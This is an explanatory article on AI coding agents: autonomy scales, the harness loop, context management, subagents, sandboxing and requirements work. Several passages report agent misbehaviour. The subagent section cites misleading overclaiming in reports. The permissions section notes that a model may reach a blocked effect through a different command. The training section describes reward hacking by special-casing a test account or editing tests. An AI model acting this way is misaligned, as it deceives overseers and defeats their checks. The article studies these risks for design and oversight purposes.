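# Agentic software engineering: AI agents as participants in building software, and who oversees and answers for their work

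## What separates a software engineering agent from a coding tool?

Agentic software engineering is the building and maintenance of software with AI agents. A language model is a neural network, trained on text and code, that produces text and code in reply to a prompt. A software engineering agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can plan a change to a program, make it, run the program and submit the result. Earlier AI coding tools only suggested text, and a programmer did everything else. Current agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits such systems with hundreds of thousands of accepted changes to software projects.

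Hassan and colleagues call the concept of an agent "loosely defined", but the distinction between an agent and a tool matters in practice. A tool's suggestion does nothing until somebody accepts it, whereas an agent can install a package, overwrite a file or send a change to a whole team before anybody has read the code.

### How software gets made

Programming is only part of software engineering. *Toward Agentic Software Engineering Beyond Code* (Hoda, 2025) starts from the standard definition of the field as "a systematic, disciplined, quantifiable approach to the development, operation, and maintenance of software". People first work out what the software must do and under what constraints (requirements), and then how its parts will fit together (design). They write the code, test it and review one another's changes. Then they release the software to users and maintain it, often for many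 years. Under the Waterfall model, which Royce introduced in 1970, teams in practice went through these stages in sequence. Teams using Agile methods, now the default, repeat them in short cycles.

A software project's files are stored in a repository, a shared store that keeps every file's revision history. To fix a bug, a developer opens a branch, a parallel version of the repository, and edits the files there without changing the main version. Each saved change is a commit, and the difference between two versions is a diff. The developer then opens a pull request, which the hosting service GitHub defines as a set of proposed changes that a repository's collaborators accept or reject.

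The change then goes through two checks. Continuous integration automatically builds the software with the change included and runs the test suite, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as expected. A maintainer, a person with authority over the project, also reads the diff. If both checks go well, the maintainer merges the pull request and the change becomes part of the main code. GitHub's glossary describes continuous integration as starting "once a person commits a change", but an agent can also make that commit.

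### One request, three tools

Hassan and colleagues use "add a caching layer" as their example of a goal that a programmer might give an agent. Suppose an online shop asks its database for the same product list every time someone opens the front page. A caching layer keeps a recent copy of the list in fast memory and serves that instead. The code is short, but it is hard to decide which queries to cache, how long to keep each copy and what to do when a price changes, because a copy that isn't updated will keep showing the old price.

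With autocomplete, the programmer makes all of those decisions. They open the right file and start typing a function that checks the cache first. The tool proposes the rest of the line or function, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing.

With a chat assistant, the programmer describes the problem and gets back code with an explanation. They copy the code into the project, run it, hit an error, paste the error into the chat and try the second version. The reply may well include a warning about stale prices, but the programmer has to find out whether this shop updates its prices in one place or in five.

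With an agent, the programmer may have nothing more to do after the one-sentence request until the code is ready. The agent searches the repository for database calls, finds the places where prices change, edits several files, and writes and runs a test for a price change. The test fails because one of the update routes leaves the old copy in place. The error message goes directly back to the model, which corrects the code, and the test passes. The agent then opens a pull request for the programmer to review.

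The chat assistant and the agent might run on the same model and write much the same code, but a person has to pass error messages back to the chat assistant, while the agent receives them directly. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, describing a language model as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback on them.

They also measured how much this matters. Their main test was SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) of 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories of popular Python packages, where a fix counts if the tests pass afterwards. In one set-up a search program picked out the files that looked relevant and the model GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fix in one go. It resolved 1.31% of the tasks. The same model inside SWE-agent, with commands for searching, viewing, editing and running code, resolved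 12.47%. On a subset of 300 tasks Yang and colleagues also tried a middle version, in which the model had only an ordinary command line:

| Set-up, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks resolved (of 300) |
|---|---|
| One-shot fix from retrieved files | 2.67% |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.00% |
| Loop with SWE-agent's own commands | 18.00% |

Slightly more than half of the gain seems to come from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest from better tools. The comparison is imperfect because the agent also does its own searching, and on the full benchmark it cost about twelve times as much per resolved task ($1.59 against $0.13). Still, the model was the same in every row, so retraining doesn't explain the gain.

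### From Copilot to Codex

Code editors could complete single words long before they used machine learning. Machine learning began to change what they could offer around 2018, first with a tool named TabNine, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026). On 29 June 2021, GitHub launched a technical preview of Copilot, an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or entire functions (GitHub, 2021). ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and programmers could ask for code in plain language. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on oversight in regulated industries, divides these years into three phases: autocomplete from 2021 to 2023, conversational assistants from 2023 to 2024, and agentic coding from 2024. Each phase begins when a new kind of tool arrived, and autocomplete remained available after 2023.

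Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described a system that plans a task and then works with a command line, a code editor and a browser. Cognition tested it on a random quarter of SWE-bench and reported that it resolved 13.86% of the issues. The best earlier figure was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that were told which files to edit. Princeton researchers released SWE-agent as open source in May. Hassan and colleagues note that by mid-2025 the leading agents had passed 70% on a version of the benchmark with 500 human-checked tasks.

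In 2025 the large AI laboratories released their own agents. Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview on 24 February. Programmers run it from a terminal, where it can search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and push commits to GitHub, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). OpenAI's agent, Codex, followed on 16 May. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explains that it works in the cloud on a copy of the user's repository, typically for 1 to 30 minutes per task, and can handle many tasks in parallel. The user can turn the result into a pull request. OpenAI told users that it was still essential to review all of the agent's code by hand before integrating or running it.

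Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had already used the name Codex for the 2021 model behind the original Copilot. That model completed code in an editor, while the newer Codex is an agent that runs on a different model, so the names companies give these systems are not a reliable way to classify them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a style of programming in which people accept generated code with little inspection or understanding of it. He thought it suited throwaway weekend projects. By the time Collins Dictionary made it the Word of the Year for 2025, many people used it for almost any software development through conversation with an AI. Jha and colleagues adopt this broad sense. The narrow sense seems more useful, because someone unfamiliar with a project would want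 to know whether anybody checked the code. It also describes how a person works rather than which tool they use, so it covers someone who pastes code from a chat window without reading it but not someone who reviews an agent's pull request line by line.

### Six levels, after the self-driving car

Car makers and regulators describe automated driving with the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels, and Hassan and colleagues modeled a scale for software on them.

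| Level | What goes in and what comes out | Examples | Driving parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual coding | A person types everything | Plain text editors | No automation |
| 1. Token assistance | An editing intention becomes the next few words of code | Standard autocomplete | One driver aid, such as cruise control |
| 2. Task-agentic | A planned change, such as the description of a function, becomes a block of code | GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer | The car steers and sets its speed; a human supervises constantly |
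| 3. Goal-agentic | A technical goal ("add a caching layer") becomes a detailed plan of code changes | Devin, Claude Code, Jules and Codex aim for this level | The car drives itself under some conditions; the driver stays ready to intervene |
| 4. Specialised domain autonomy | A broad mandate in one domain ("ensure the reliability of the payment service") becomes a list of technical goals | A frontier that the most advanced models are beginning to target | The car needs no driver inside a limited area |
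| 5. General domain autonomy | A general mandate ("ensure all our systems are robust") becomes mandates for particular domains, including unfamiliar ones | None exists | The car drives anywhere, in all conditions |

From Level 2 upwards, each level's output is the input to the level below. A Level 5 system would break "ensure all our systems are robust" into mandates, such as making the payment service reliable. A Level 4 system would turn that mandate into goals, such as adding a caching layer. Level 3 turns the caching layer into a plan, and Level 2 turns each step of the plan into code. Hassan and colleagues think the industry is now moving from Level 2 to Level 3. They consider this a change in kind because people then have to decide how far to trust work whose steps they did not lay out, and how to verify it.

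### Problems with the scale

The scale is supposed to measure autonomy, but Hassan and colleagues define autonomy in two ways. When they introduce the levels, they define agency as the capacity to carry out plans towards a given goal, and autonomy as the capacity to form the goals. Later, when they sort existing systems, they define agency as carrying out a given plan and autonomy as forming the plan. The agent that added the caching layer was given a goal by a person and worked out the steps itself, so it has no autonomy on the first definition and a lot on the second. The entry for Level 3 doesn't settle which definition applies, because it allows the plan to be either "self-devised or human-guided".

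A Level 4 system is described as setting its own technical goals within a domain. The example given is GPT-5's specialisation in building web pages, including its good visual taste. This example shows depth of skill, but a model could have excellent taste in web pages and still need somebody to give it every goal.

The parallel with driving is also imperfect. With cars, an important question is who has to watch the road. The software levels rank how broad a request the system can take, which doesn't necessarily determine how closely a person supervises it. Jha and colleagues built a rival scale, also with six levels, based on what the agent may do without permission and what a person still has to approve. At their L2, the agent proposes edits across several files, and a person approves each set. At L3, it runs commands and installs packages while a person supervises the session. At L4, it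 works unattended, and a person approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request. At L5, it starts maintenance tasks on its own, under policies that people set.

If the agent adds the caching layer overnight and leaves a pull request for the morning, it is working at Level 3 on Hassan and colleagues' scale and L4 on Jha and colleagues' scale. If a programmer approves each risky command as the agent works, it stays at Level 3 on Hassan's scale but drops to L3 on Jha's. Jha's scale, which is based on approval, is more informative for oversight because it shows when a mistake can reach shared systems before a person has looked. Jha and colleagues also stress that their levels describe how people use an agent, not the product itself, so one agent can work at L2 in the morning and L4 in the afternoon.

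*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has another scale, with five levels, numbered from 0, that divide authority between people and AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another adaptation of the driving levels, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for AI agents in general. "Level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker names the scale.

The same system can sit at different levels of a single scale depending on the task. The best numbers on this come from AI research rather than ordinary software. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on building a language model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors each rated how far AI had run 11 kinds of task in their own work, on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying systems reached level 4, where the AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set. Designing the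 model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2, where the AI follows procedures that people specify, and never went above level 3. These are nine people's opinions of their own project, so the exact levels deserve little weight, but the difference between tasks is easier to believe. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026), a qualitative analysis of texts, recommends judging maturity by class of task, with more automation for routine, well-specified changes and closer human supervision for novel design, ambiguous requirements and safety-critical systems.

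### A higher bar: the AI software engineer

Cognition called Devin an AI software engineer. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, ask what a system would have to do to earn that title, and they set four conditions:

1. It handles a range of work beyond coding, such as shifting requirements, design, testing and operations, and refines its work as information comes in.
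2. It shows agency by planning and using tools, and not only on code.
3. It collaborates, which includes coordination, feedback and negotiation with human colleagues.
4. It respects human values and ethical responsibility, justifies its decisions, and supports accountability and oversight.

They acknowledge that this is a higher standard than "autonomous coding", and the Devin announcement gives a sense of how much higher. It demonstrates planning and tool use, which are relevant to the second condition, and bug fixes and deployed websites, which are relevant to part of the first. Wu also wrote that Devin reports its progress and accepts feedback, which covers some of the third condition. The announcement doesn't show Devin negotiating, and it covers almost nothing in the fourth condition.

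The fourth condition is the hardest to pin down. In their general statement, Aleti and colleagues want the agent to "assume responsibilities" under accountability, but the condition itself only requires the agent to support accountability. A program can support accountability by keeping a record of its commands and test results. It is much less clear how a program could assume responsibilities, because accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a result and bear its consequences, and a program can't pay damages or lose its job. Under that definition, the fourth condition is partly a requirement on the people around the agent.

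There is a good case for the strict view. Professional engineers spend much of their day on work other than coding, as Aleti and colleagues note from studies of practice, and a buyer of a system called a "software engineer" may expect it to do all of that work. But the four conditions would be a poor way to decide which systems deserve study or supervision, because a system that fails three of them can still break a build or leak a password.

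Hoda makes the related argument about the field as a whole. Existing visions of agentic software engineering, including that of Hassan and colleagues, are "primarily focused" on programming, and Hoda wants a "whole of process" view that also takes in requirements, design, operations and ethical alignment. In support Hoda cites a review of 395 papers on language models in software engineering, in which software development, meaning programming, was the activity that researchers had studied most. (Hoda is also an author of *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, so these are two statements of one position more than two independent ones.)

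The six levels partly support the criticism. The system is given a technical goal at Level 3 and a technical mandate at Levels 4 and 5. No level includes finding out what the shop's customers want or settling a dispute between two departments about what to build, so the scale doesn't cover this kind of requirements work.

### A working definition

It seems best to define the field broadly, as Hoda asks, but to define an agent narrowly. A software engineering agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act on a codebase, see the results and continue towards a goal. Its autonomy is the extent to which people let it choose its plans and, at the highest levels, its goals. This orders the two meanings of autonomy in Hassan and colleagues' paper, with the choice of plans coming before the choice of goals. A system doesn't have to work in a team, behave ethically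 or do good work to count as an agent.

For most systems the deciding question is what picks the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which code that a developer wrote in advance determines the sequence of model calls and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Hassan and colleagues draw nearly the same line but use the word "agent" on both sides of it, with "workflow agents" on one and "autonomous agents" on the other. Anthropic's usage is the clearer of the two, and it sorts most of the borderline cases:

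- Autocomplete is out. It proposes text and never learns whether the text worked. A chat assistant that only replies is out for the same reason, although the same product becomes an agent once its user lets it edit files, run them and act on the results.
- Fixed workflows are out, even good ones. Agentless, a well-known system for fixing bugs, follows a set route: it retrieves files, narrows down the place to edit, generates up to 40 candidate fixes and throws away those that break existing tests. In systems of this type, as Anthropic describes them, ordinary software takes over much of the choice of which files to look at and which tests to run. Such systems compete with agents on the same benchmarks, so they remain useful for comparison.
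- Systems in which one model splits up a job and hands the parts to others could go either way. Anthropic lists them as workflows, though the model and not the developer chooses the parts. If the lead model sees what comes back and can change course, the system meets the definition. If it splits the job once and a script glues the pieces together, it doesn't.
- Review bots depend on how they work. Anthropic gives the example of several prompts that each check a piece of code for vulnerabilities and flag what they find, and that is a workflow. A reviewer that runs the tests, follows a suspicious call into another file and then chooses where to look next is an agent, although it may never write a line of the product.
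- An agent that has to ask permission before every command is still an agent, with little room to act alone. The model proposes each next step in the light of the last result, and the person at the keyboard has a veto.

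## How does an agent turn a request into a working change?

A language model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, opens files and runs tests for it. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the updated prompt to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's Codex repeats this cycle until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

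Most agents use some version of this loop. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven relied mainly on a simple loop like the one in Codex, and 11 combined several patterns, such as planning first or making several attempts at a fix. The agents had between 0 and 37 tools, but every agent that let the model act on its own gave it ways to read, search, edit and execute code.

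### Adding rate limiting, step by step

Suppose a developer at the online shop types "add rate limiting to the orders API". Other programs use the orders API to place and look up orders, and rate limiting caps how many requests they can send in a given time. The developer hasn't said what the cap should be or whether it applies per customer or per network address.

The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains general instructions, the tool list, the permissions, any instruction file from the project, the current folder and finally the request. It doesn't contain the codebase, which is usually much too large. The model therefore begins by requesting a search for "orders", and the harness runs the search and returns the matching file names. The model then requests a few of those files, and the harness returns their contents. One of them shows that the login page already has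 a rate limiter.

Next, the model writes a plan to reuse the login limiter, apply it to the orders API and add a test. The harness mostly just stores this plan as more text, although Codex has a tool for keeping it up to date. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the model can explore the project and propose a plan but not edit the source files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

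To edit a file, the model outputs the new lines and where they go. The harness checks that the permissions allow the edit and then writes the file. Claude Code saves a copy of the old version first so that the user can undo the change.

The model then issues a call to run the test suite, and the harness runs it and captures the output. One old test fails because it places 150 orders in quick succession, imitating a bulk import from the warehouse, and the new limiter blocks it after 100. The harness returns the error message without interpreting it, so the model has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. It could give the warehouse a higher limit, raise the limit for everyone or delete the test, and the harness would carry out any of these if the permissions allowed it. The model gives the warehouse a higher limit and runs the tests again through the harness, and they all pass.

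Finally, the model writes a title and description for the pull request and gives the harness the commands that commit the change and send it to GitHub. The harness may pause for the developer's approval before running them, because this step reaches an outside server. The model then writes a closing message, which ends the run.

The harness never confirms that the orders API now has the rate limiting the developer wanted. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run stops when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information. The harness can also end a run early. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes caps on passes through the loop and on spending, and recommends a budget because open-ended requests can otherwise run for a long time.

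### Working within the context window

The context window is the most text a model can consider at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Codex sends the entire conversation history with every model call, so each file the model reads and each test log stays in the prompt. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and exhaust the window.

Performance can suffer before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall information from the text less accurately as the amount of text grows. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, saw something similar in coding runs of up to 20 hours. A single agent with a long conversation kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. When the researchers handed its code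 to a series of new sessions with empty conversations, these made faster early progress on all three tasks tested.

One way harnesses manage the context window is compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation and the run continues from the summary. Claude Code keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and discards old tool output. Compaction can lose a detail that looks unimportant when the model writes the summary but matters later. If the developer mentioned at the start that the warehouse sends orders in bulk, compaction might remove the only record of it.

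Agents can also keep notes in a file outside the context window and read them later. Claude Code saves some notes automatically and loads the beginning of its memory file at the start of each session.

Instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold a project's standing rules. Claude Code includes its instruction file with every request, so the rules survive compaction. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such files, but they don't seem to make agents much more successful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known repositories. Files written by a model raised costs by 20% or more and slightly lowered the success rate, though the drop could easily be chance. Files written by the projects' own developers raised success by 2.4%, which could also be chance.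 The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more and so increased the cost.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, though with at most 17 tasks per agent the study could have missed a modest one. In one project the files did seem to save time. They included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. That result rests on five tasks, but it suggests the files are useful for facts about a project that an agent can't easily discover by reading the code. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic similarly advises users to keep their files short and devote them mostly to a codebase's pitfalls. It also reports cutting over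 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

### Subagents and parallel agents

A subagent is a separate agent that does part of the job for the main agent. It usually starts with an empty conversation, and only its final report enters the main agent's context window. According to Anthropic, a subagent might use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. In the rate-limiting example, the main agent could ask a subagent which programs call the orders API and get back a list instead of the contents of a hundred files.

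The main agent then has to rely on the subagent's report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared runs that had to use subagents with runs that couldn't. With subagents, the agents opened an average of 97.3% of the files, up from 86.9%, and read more of each one, but when a review was incomplete, their reports were still misleading. *Delegent* (2026) uses subagents to save money, with a cheaper model searching and testing while the main model writes the code. Its instructions tell the main model that subagents' reports can be wrong and that it should check any fact its fix depends on.

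Subagents can also work in parallel. Lyu and colleagues tested this on tasks that involved building a whole program or library, scored with tests the agents couldn't see. On randomly drawn tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent with the same budget did at least as well.

Subagents helped more on some hard tasks. When rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests, and with subagents it passed 77%. Lyu and colleagues also told the single agent to run the original program first, record how it behaved and check the new version against that record. It then passed 75%, at a fraction of the cost of using subagents, so most of the benefit on this task seems to have come from extra checking rather than extra agents. With the newer GPT-6.1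 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without the instruction, and subagents added 2 percentage points.

Agents that edit the same files at the same time can overwrite one another's work. Claude Code can prevent this by giving each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, but their changes can still conflict in meaning. Suppose one agent writes a limiter that looks up "customer_id" while another renames that field to "account_id". Each version passes its own tests, and the two merge cleanly because they touch different lines, but the limiter now looks up a field that no longer exists. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes this kind of failure and notes that nobody sees it until the branches are merged.

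*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reproduced the problem with 12 helper functions from Django, a Python web framework. The parallel changes interfered 97% of the time, and an accurate message about the other agent's change fixed 82% of the failures. The researchers constructed these cases to provoke interference, so the figures don't show how common it is. Evidence from pairs of real pull requests suggested that such failures rarely survive review. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested parallel agents that didn't know about each other. Depending on how the researchers combined the code, these agents succeeded on 51% to 54% of tasks with complementary changes and 10% to 16% of tasks with contradictory ones. Single agents succeeded on 62% to 72% of the contradictory tasks. Using a model to reconcile the changes narrowed the gap somewhat,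 but most of it remained.

It seems better to prevent conflicts between coding agents working in parallel. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* treats this as a scheduling problem, giving each agent a separate part of the code and deciding the merge order in advance. Anthropic likewise advises users of its agent teams to give each member a different set of files.

### Permissions and isolated environments

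The harness also limits what a tool call can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's own computer can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. It could run the rate-limiting tests without asking but would need approval to download a new library.

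The cloud version of Codex installs the libraries a project needs while the network is on, then removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts. If the agent later reads a file containing a malicious instruction, it can't leak those secrets because it doesn't have them. The agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

When Claude Code refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call. Anthropic says the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. A rule that blocks one command may therefore lead the model to use another with the same effect, so the rule has to cover the effect as well as the command.

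Software can handle approvals instead of a person. Codex users can send approval requests to a reviewer agent, and in current versions of Claude Code, the usual starting mode uses a classifier to block risky actions instead of asking the user. Codex's reviewer looks only at actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. An edit that adds an incorrect rate limiter inside the project folder would therefore go ahead without review at this stage.

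The protection has gaps too. Codex's sandbox covers its own command-line tool, but tools the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Claude Code can undo edits to files but not changes to a remote database.

### Training against tests

Yang and colleagues' SWE-agent results showed how much a harness can improve the performance of an unchanged model. AI companies also train models to work as agents, often by reinforcement learning with automatic tests. The model attempts a programming task many times in an isolated environment. After each attempt, a program runs the tests and assigns a score, for example 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

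This works well for code because tests take little compute to run and no person has to grade each attempt. The score reflects the whole attempt, so a model can learn to search before it edits, or to rerun the tests after a fix, without anyone writing those habits as rules. Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies now train models on the tools in their own harnesses, which can make the models substantially better at coding than they are with a simpler harness.

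The weakness is that the score depends on the tests and not on the request. Suppose the test for the orders API sends 101 requests from one test account and expects the API to refuse the last one. At least four solutions would pass:

- a correct limiter
- a limiter that counts separately on each of the shop's four servers, so that a real customer could send 400 requests
- code that recognises the test account and refuses its 101st request
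- a change to the test itself, if the agent can edit it

All four get the same score, so training reinforces whichever of them the model happens to produce. If the shortcuts are easier to find than the correct solution, the model will produce them more often and training will reinforce them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the model intending to cheat.

Hiding the tests or restoring the original test files before scoring removes the fourth option. Khatri did this when measuring agents, adding the project's own tests only after the agent had finished. Catching the limiter that counts separately on each server still requires a better test, and good tests are hard to produce in bulk. The tests that Gloaguen and colleagues used for their 138 new tasks exercised 75% of the changed code on average, and only 2.5% in the worst case. Some of their generated tests were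 too closely fitted to one solution, so the researchers improved them by hand. These tests were built to evaluate agents, but tests for training probably have similar faults.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents took an average of about 12 to 57 steps per task, depending mainly on the model. Larger jobs take many more, and small error rates compound over that many steps. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of succeeding and nothing repairs the errors, the whole task has about a 37% chance of succeeding (0.99^100).

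If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, a step leaves an error behind only when the model makes a mistake (probability 0.01) and the check misses it (probability 0.1). The probability of both is 0.001, so each step is now 99.9% reliable, and a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, gives the general formula in *Agentic Horizons*, on Codemanship's Blog: R = 1 – (1 – C)(1 – P). R is the reliability of a step, C is the probability that the model gets it right, and P is the probability that a check catches the error if it doesn't.

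| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. It also assumes that every step is equally reliable and that any unrepaired error ruins the task.

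In practice, an agent's errors aren't independent. Khatri ran Claude Code nine times on each of 15 tasks, and it succeeded in about 55% of runs overall. If the runs had been independent, each with a 55% chance of success, all nine runs of a task would have had the same result about one time in 200. In fact, most tasks passed every time or failed every time. Some failures came from a poor choice of approach. One task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead. An agent that makes a choice like this early will build the rest of its work on it. Rombaut cites studies in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones and tended to repeat the same actions.

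When errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are free of errors. In an extreme case, an agent might misunderstand one request in a hundred and get every step of that run wrong. Its average step would still be 99% reliable, but it would complete 99% of its tasks rather than 37%. Checks, however, would help less than the formula suggests. If the agent misreads the limit as applying to each server, it will probably write a test based on the same mistake, and the test will pass. A check that catches nine typing errors in ten might catch hardly any misunderstandings. The 37% and 90% figures show how quickly small errors add up, but they aren't forecasts.

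### Is each "nine" as hard as the last?

Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that raising reliability from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. Very good checks are expensive, so he suspects that beyond some length of task they cost more than the extra autonomy is worth, and that the best arrangement still has a person closely involved. He bases this on experience with high-integrity software and on a graph by the software writer Steve McConnell of the effort needed to remove defects, not on measurements of agents.

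Gorman's conclusion depends on his stronger claim that effort rises exponentially as reliability approaches 100%. If each nine took only as much effort as the last, this wouldn't be much of a wall, because one more nine lets an agent take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, as the table shows.

Better checks can raise reliability without a better model. Gorman's own formula implies this, and he considers checking each step the key to longer tasks, so the disagreement is about how many resources the checks require. On atlas, a short instruction was enough to raise the share of hidden tests passed from 47% to 75%. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports seeing a workflow with heavy automatic testing and no code review produce much better software than any workflow that relied on review. This is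 one person's experience, but it is direct experience of the kind of checking that Gorman expects to require too many resources.

Gorman also thinks models themselves are very unlikely to get much more reliable. But with no added instruction, results on atlas rose from 47% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% with GPT-6.1 Sol. This is evidence against Gorman's view, although 88% is still short of 90%, the first "nine" of reliability.

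More testing doesn't always help, though. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompting agents to write more or fewer tests changed their success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. The difference is probably that the agent rebuilding atlas could compare its work with the original program, whereas an agent that writes its own tests compares the code with its own understanding of the task. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, noticed a related gap in OpenAI's account of a harness for a large application. The account described checks on the code's structure and documentation but not on whether the software did what it was supposed to do.

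Gorman is therefore probably too pessimistic about work that has an independent standard of correctness, such as rebuilding an existing program or moving it to another programming language. His argument is stronger for new features, where somebody has to create the standard first. No test can show that the orders API has the right limit until somebody decides how many requests a customer should be able to send.

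## How far do agents take part in requirements and design?

Requirements work includes deciding how many requests a customer may send to the orders API. People find out what customers and colleagues need (elicitation), resolve conflicts between those needs (analysis and negotiation), write down the result (specification), check that it matches what people wanted (validation), and keep track of later changes (management). Designers then divide the system into parts, choose the interfaces between them, and weigh trade-offs, such as a faster response against a higher cost.

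Agents now help with many of these activities, mainly by asking questions, drafting documents and looking for gaps. There is much less evidence about this work than about coding. Researchers can score a bug fix by running a test suite, but they have no equivalent for a set of requirements. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of language model research published from 2017 to the start of 2024. Only 0.92% of the studies the review classified by activity were about design. Much of the later research tested chat assistants rather than agents.

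Developers seem to use AI most in coding and testing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Software User Roles* (Unger, Valarini and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a 2025 study by Alenezi and Akour. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier research that professionals use generative AI mainly for coding and related work. Both rely on research from 2025 or earlier, so use may have spread since then.

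### Finding out what people need

Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown for requirements work in *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE*. They surveyed practitioners, mostly in Europe, between November 2024 and March 2025. About 130 people started the questionnaire and 57 finished it. Respondents reported whether they had used generative AI for each activity, and how useful or harmful they found it for particular tasks.

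| Activity | Had used AI for it | Tasks where AI seemed useful and fairly safe | Tasks with more doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | More than half | Preparing surveys and workshops | Analysing the data collected |
| Analysis and negotiation | About 42% | Grouping requirements, finding gaps | Weighing trade-offs, building consensus |
| Specification | 66% | Structuring and drafting documents | Writing acceptance criteria, drawing diagrams |
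| Validation | 39% | Finding inconsistent or unclear requirements | Checking against what people need |
| Management | 14% | Tracking requirements | Managing changes |

The respondents were most comfortable with AI when they could check its output by reading it. They were warier of using it for tasks that depend on what stakeholders want or will accept. These are the opinions of volunteers, most of whom answered before current coding agents existed, so the percentages are probably too low for today.

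Some researchers have gone further and let a model conduct the interviews. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, tested a chatbot in 33 simulated stakeholder interviews. The chatbot made about as many errors as human interviewers and drew out a large part of the requirements. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports less favourable results for six models, which often missed needs the interviewee hadn't stated and asked generic questions early in the conversation.

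Breaux and Singhal (2026) offer a reason for this in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*. Stakeholders have tacit knowledge, which they don't mention because they don't realise they have it or can't easily put it into words. People rarely write such knowledge down, so little of it reaches a model's training data. At the online shop, the warehouse staff might never mention that they send orders in bulk, because it is obvious to them. An agent with access to the repository can still find out, as it did in the rate-limiting example when an old test failed.

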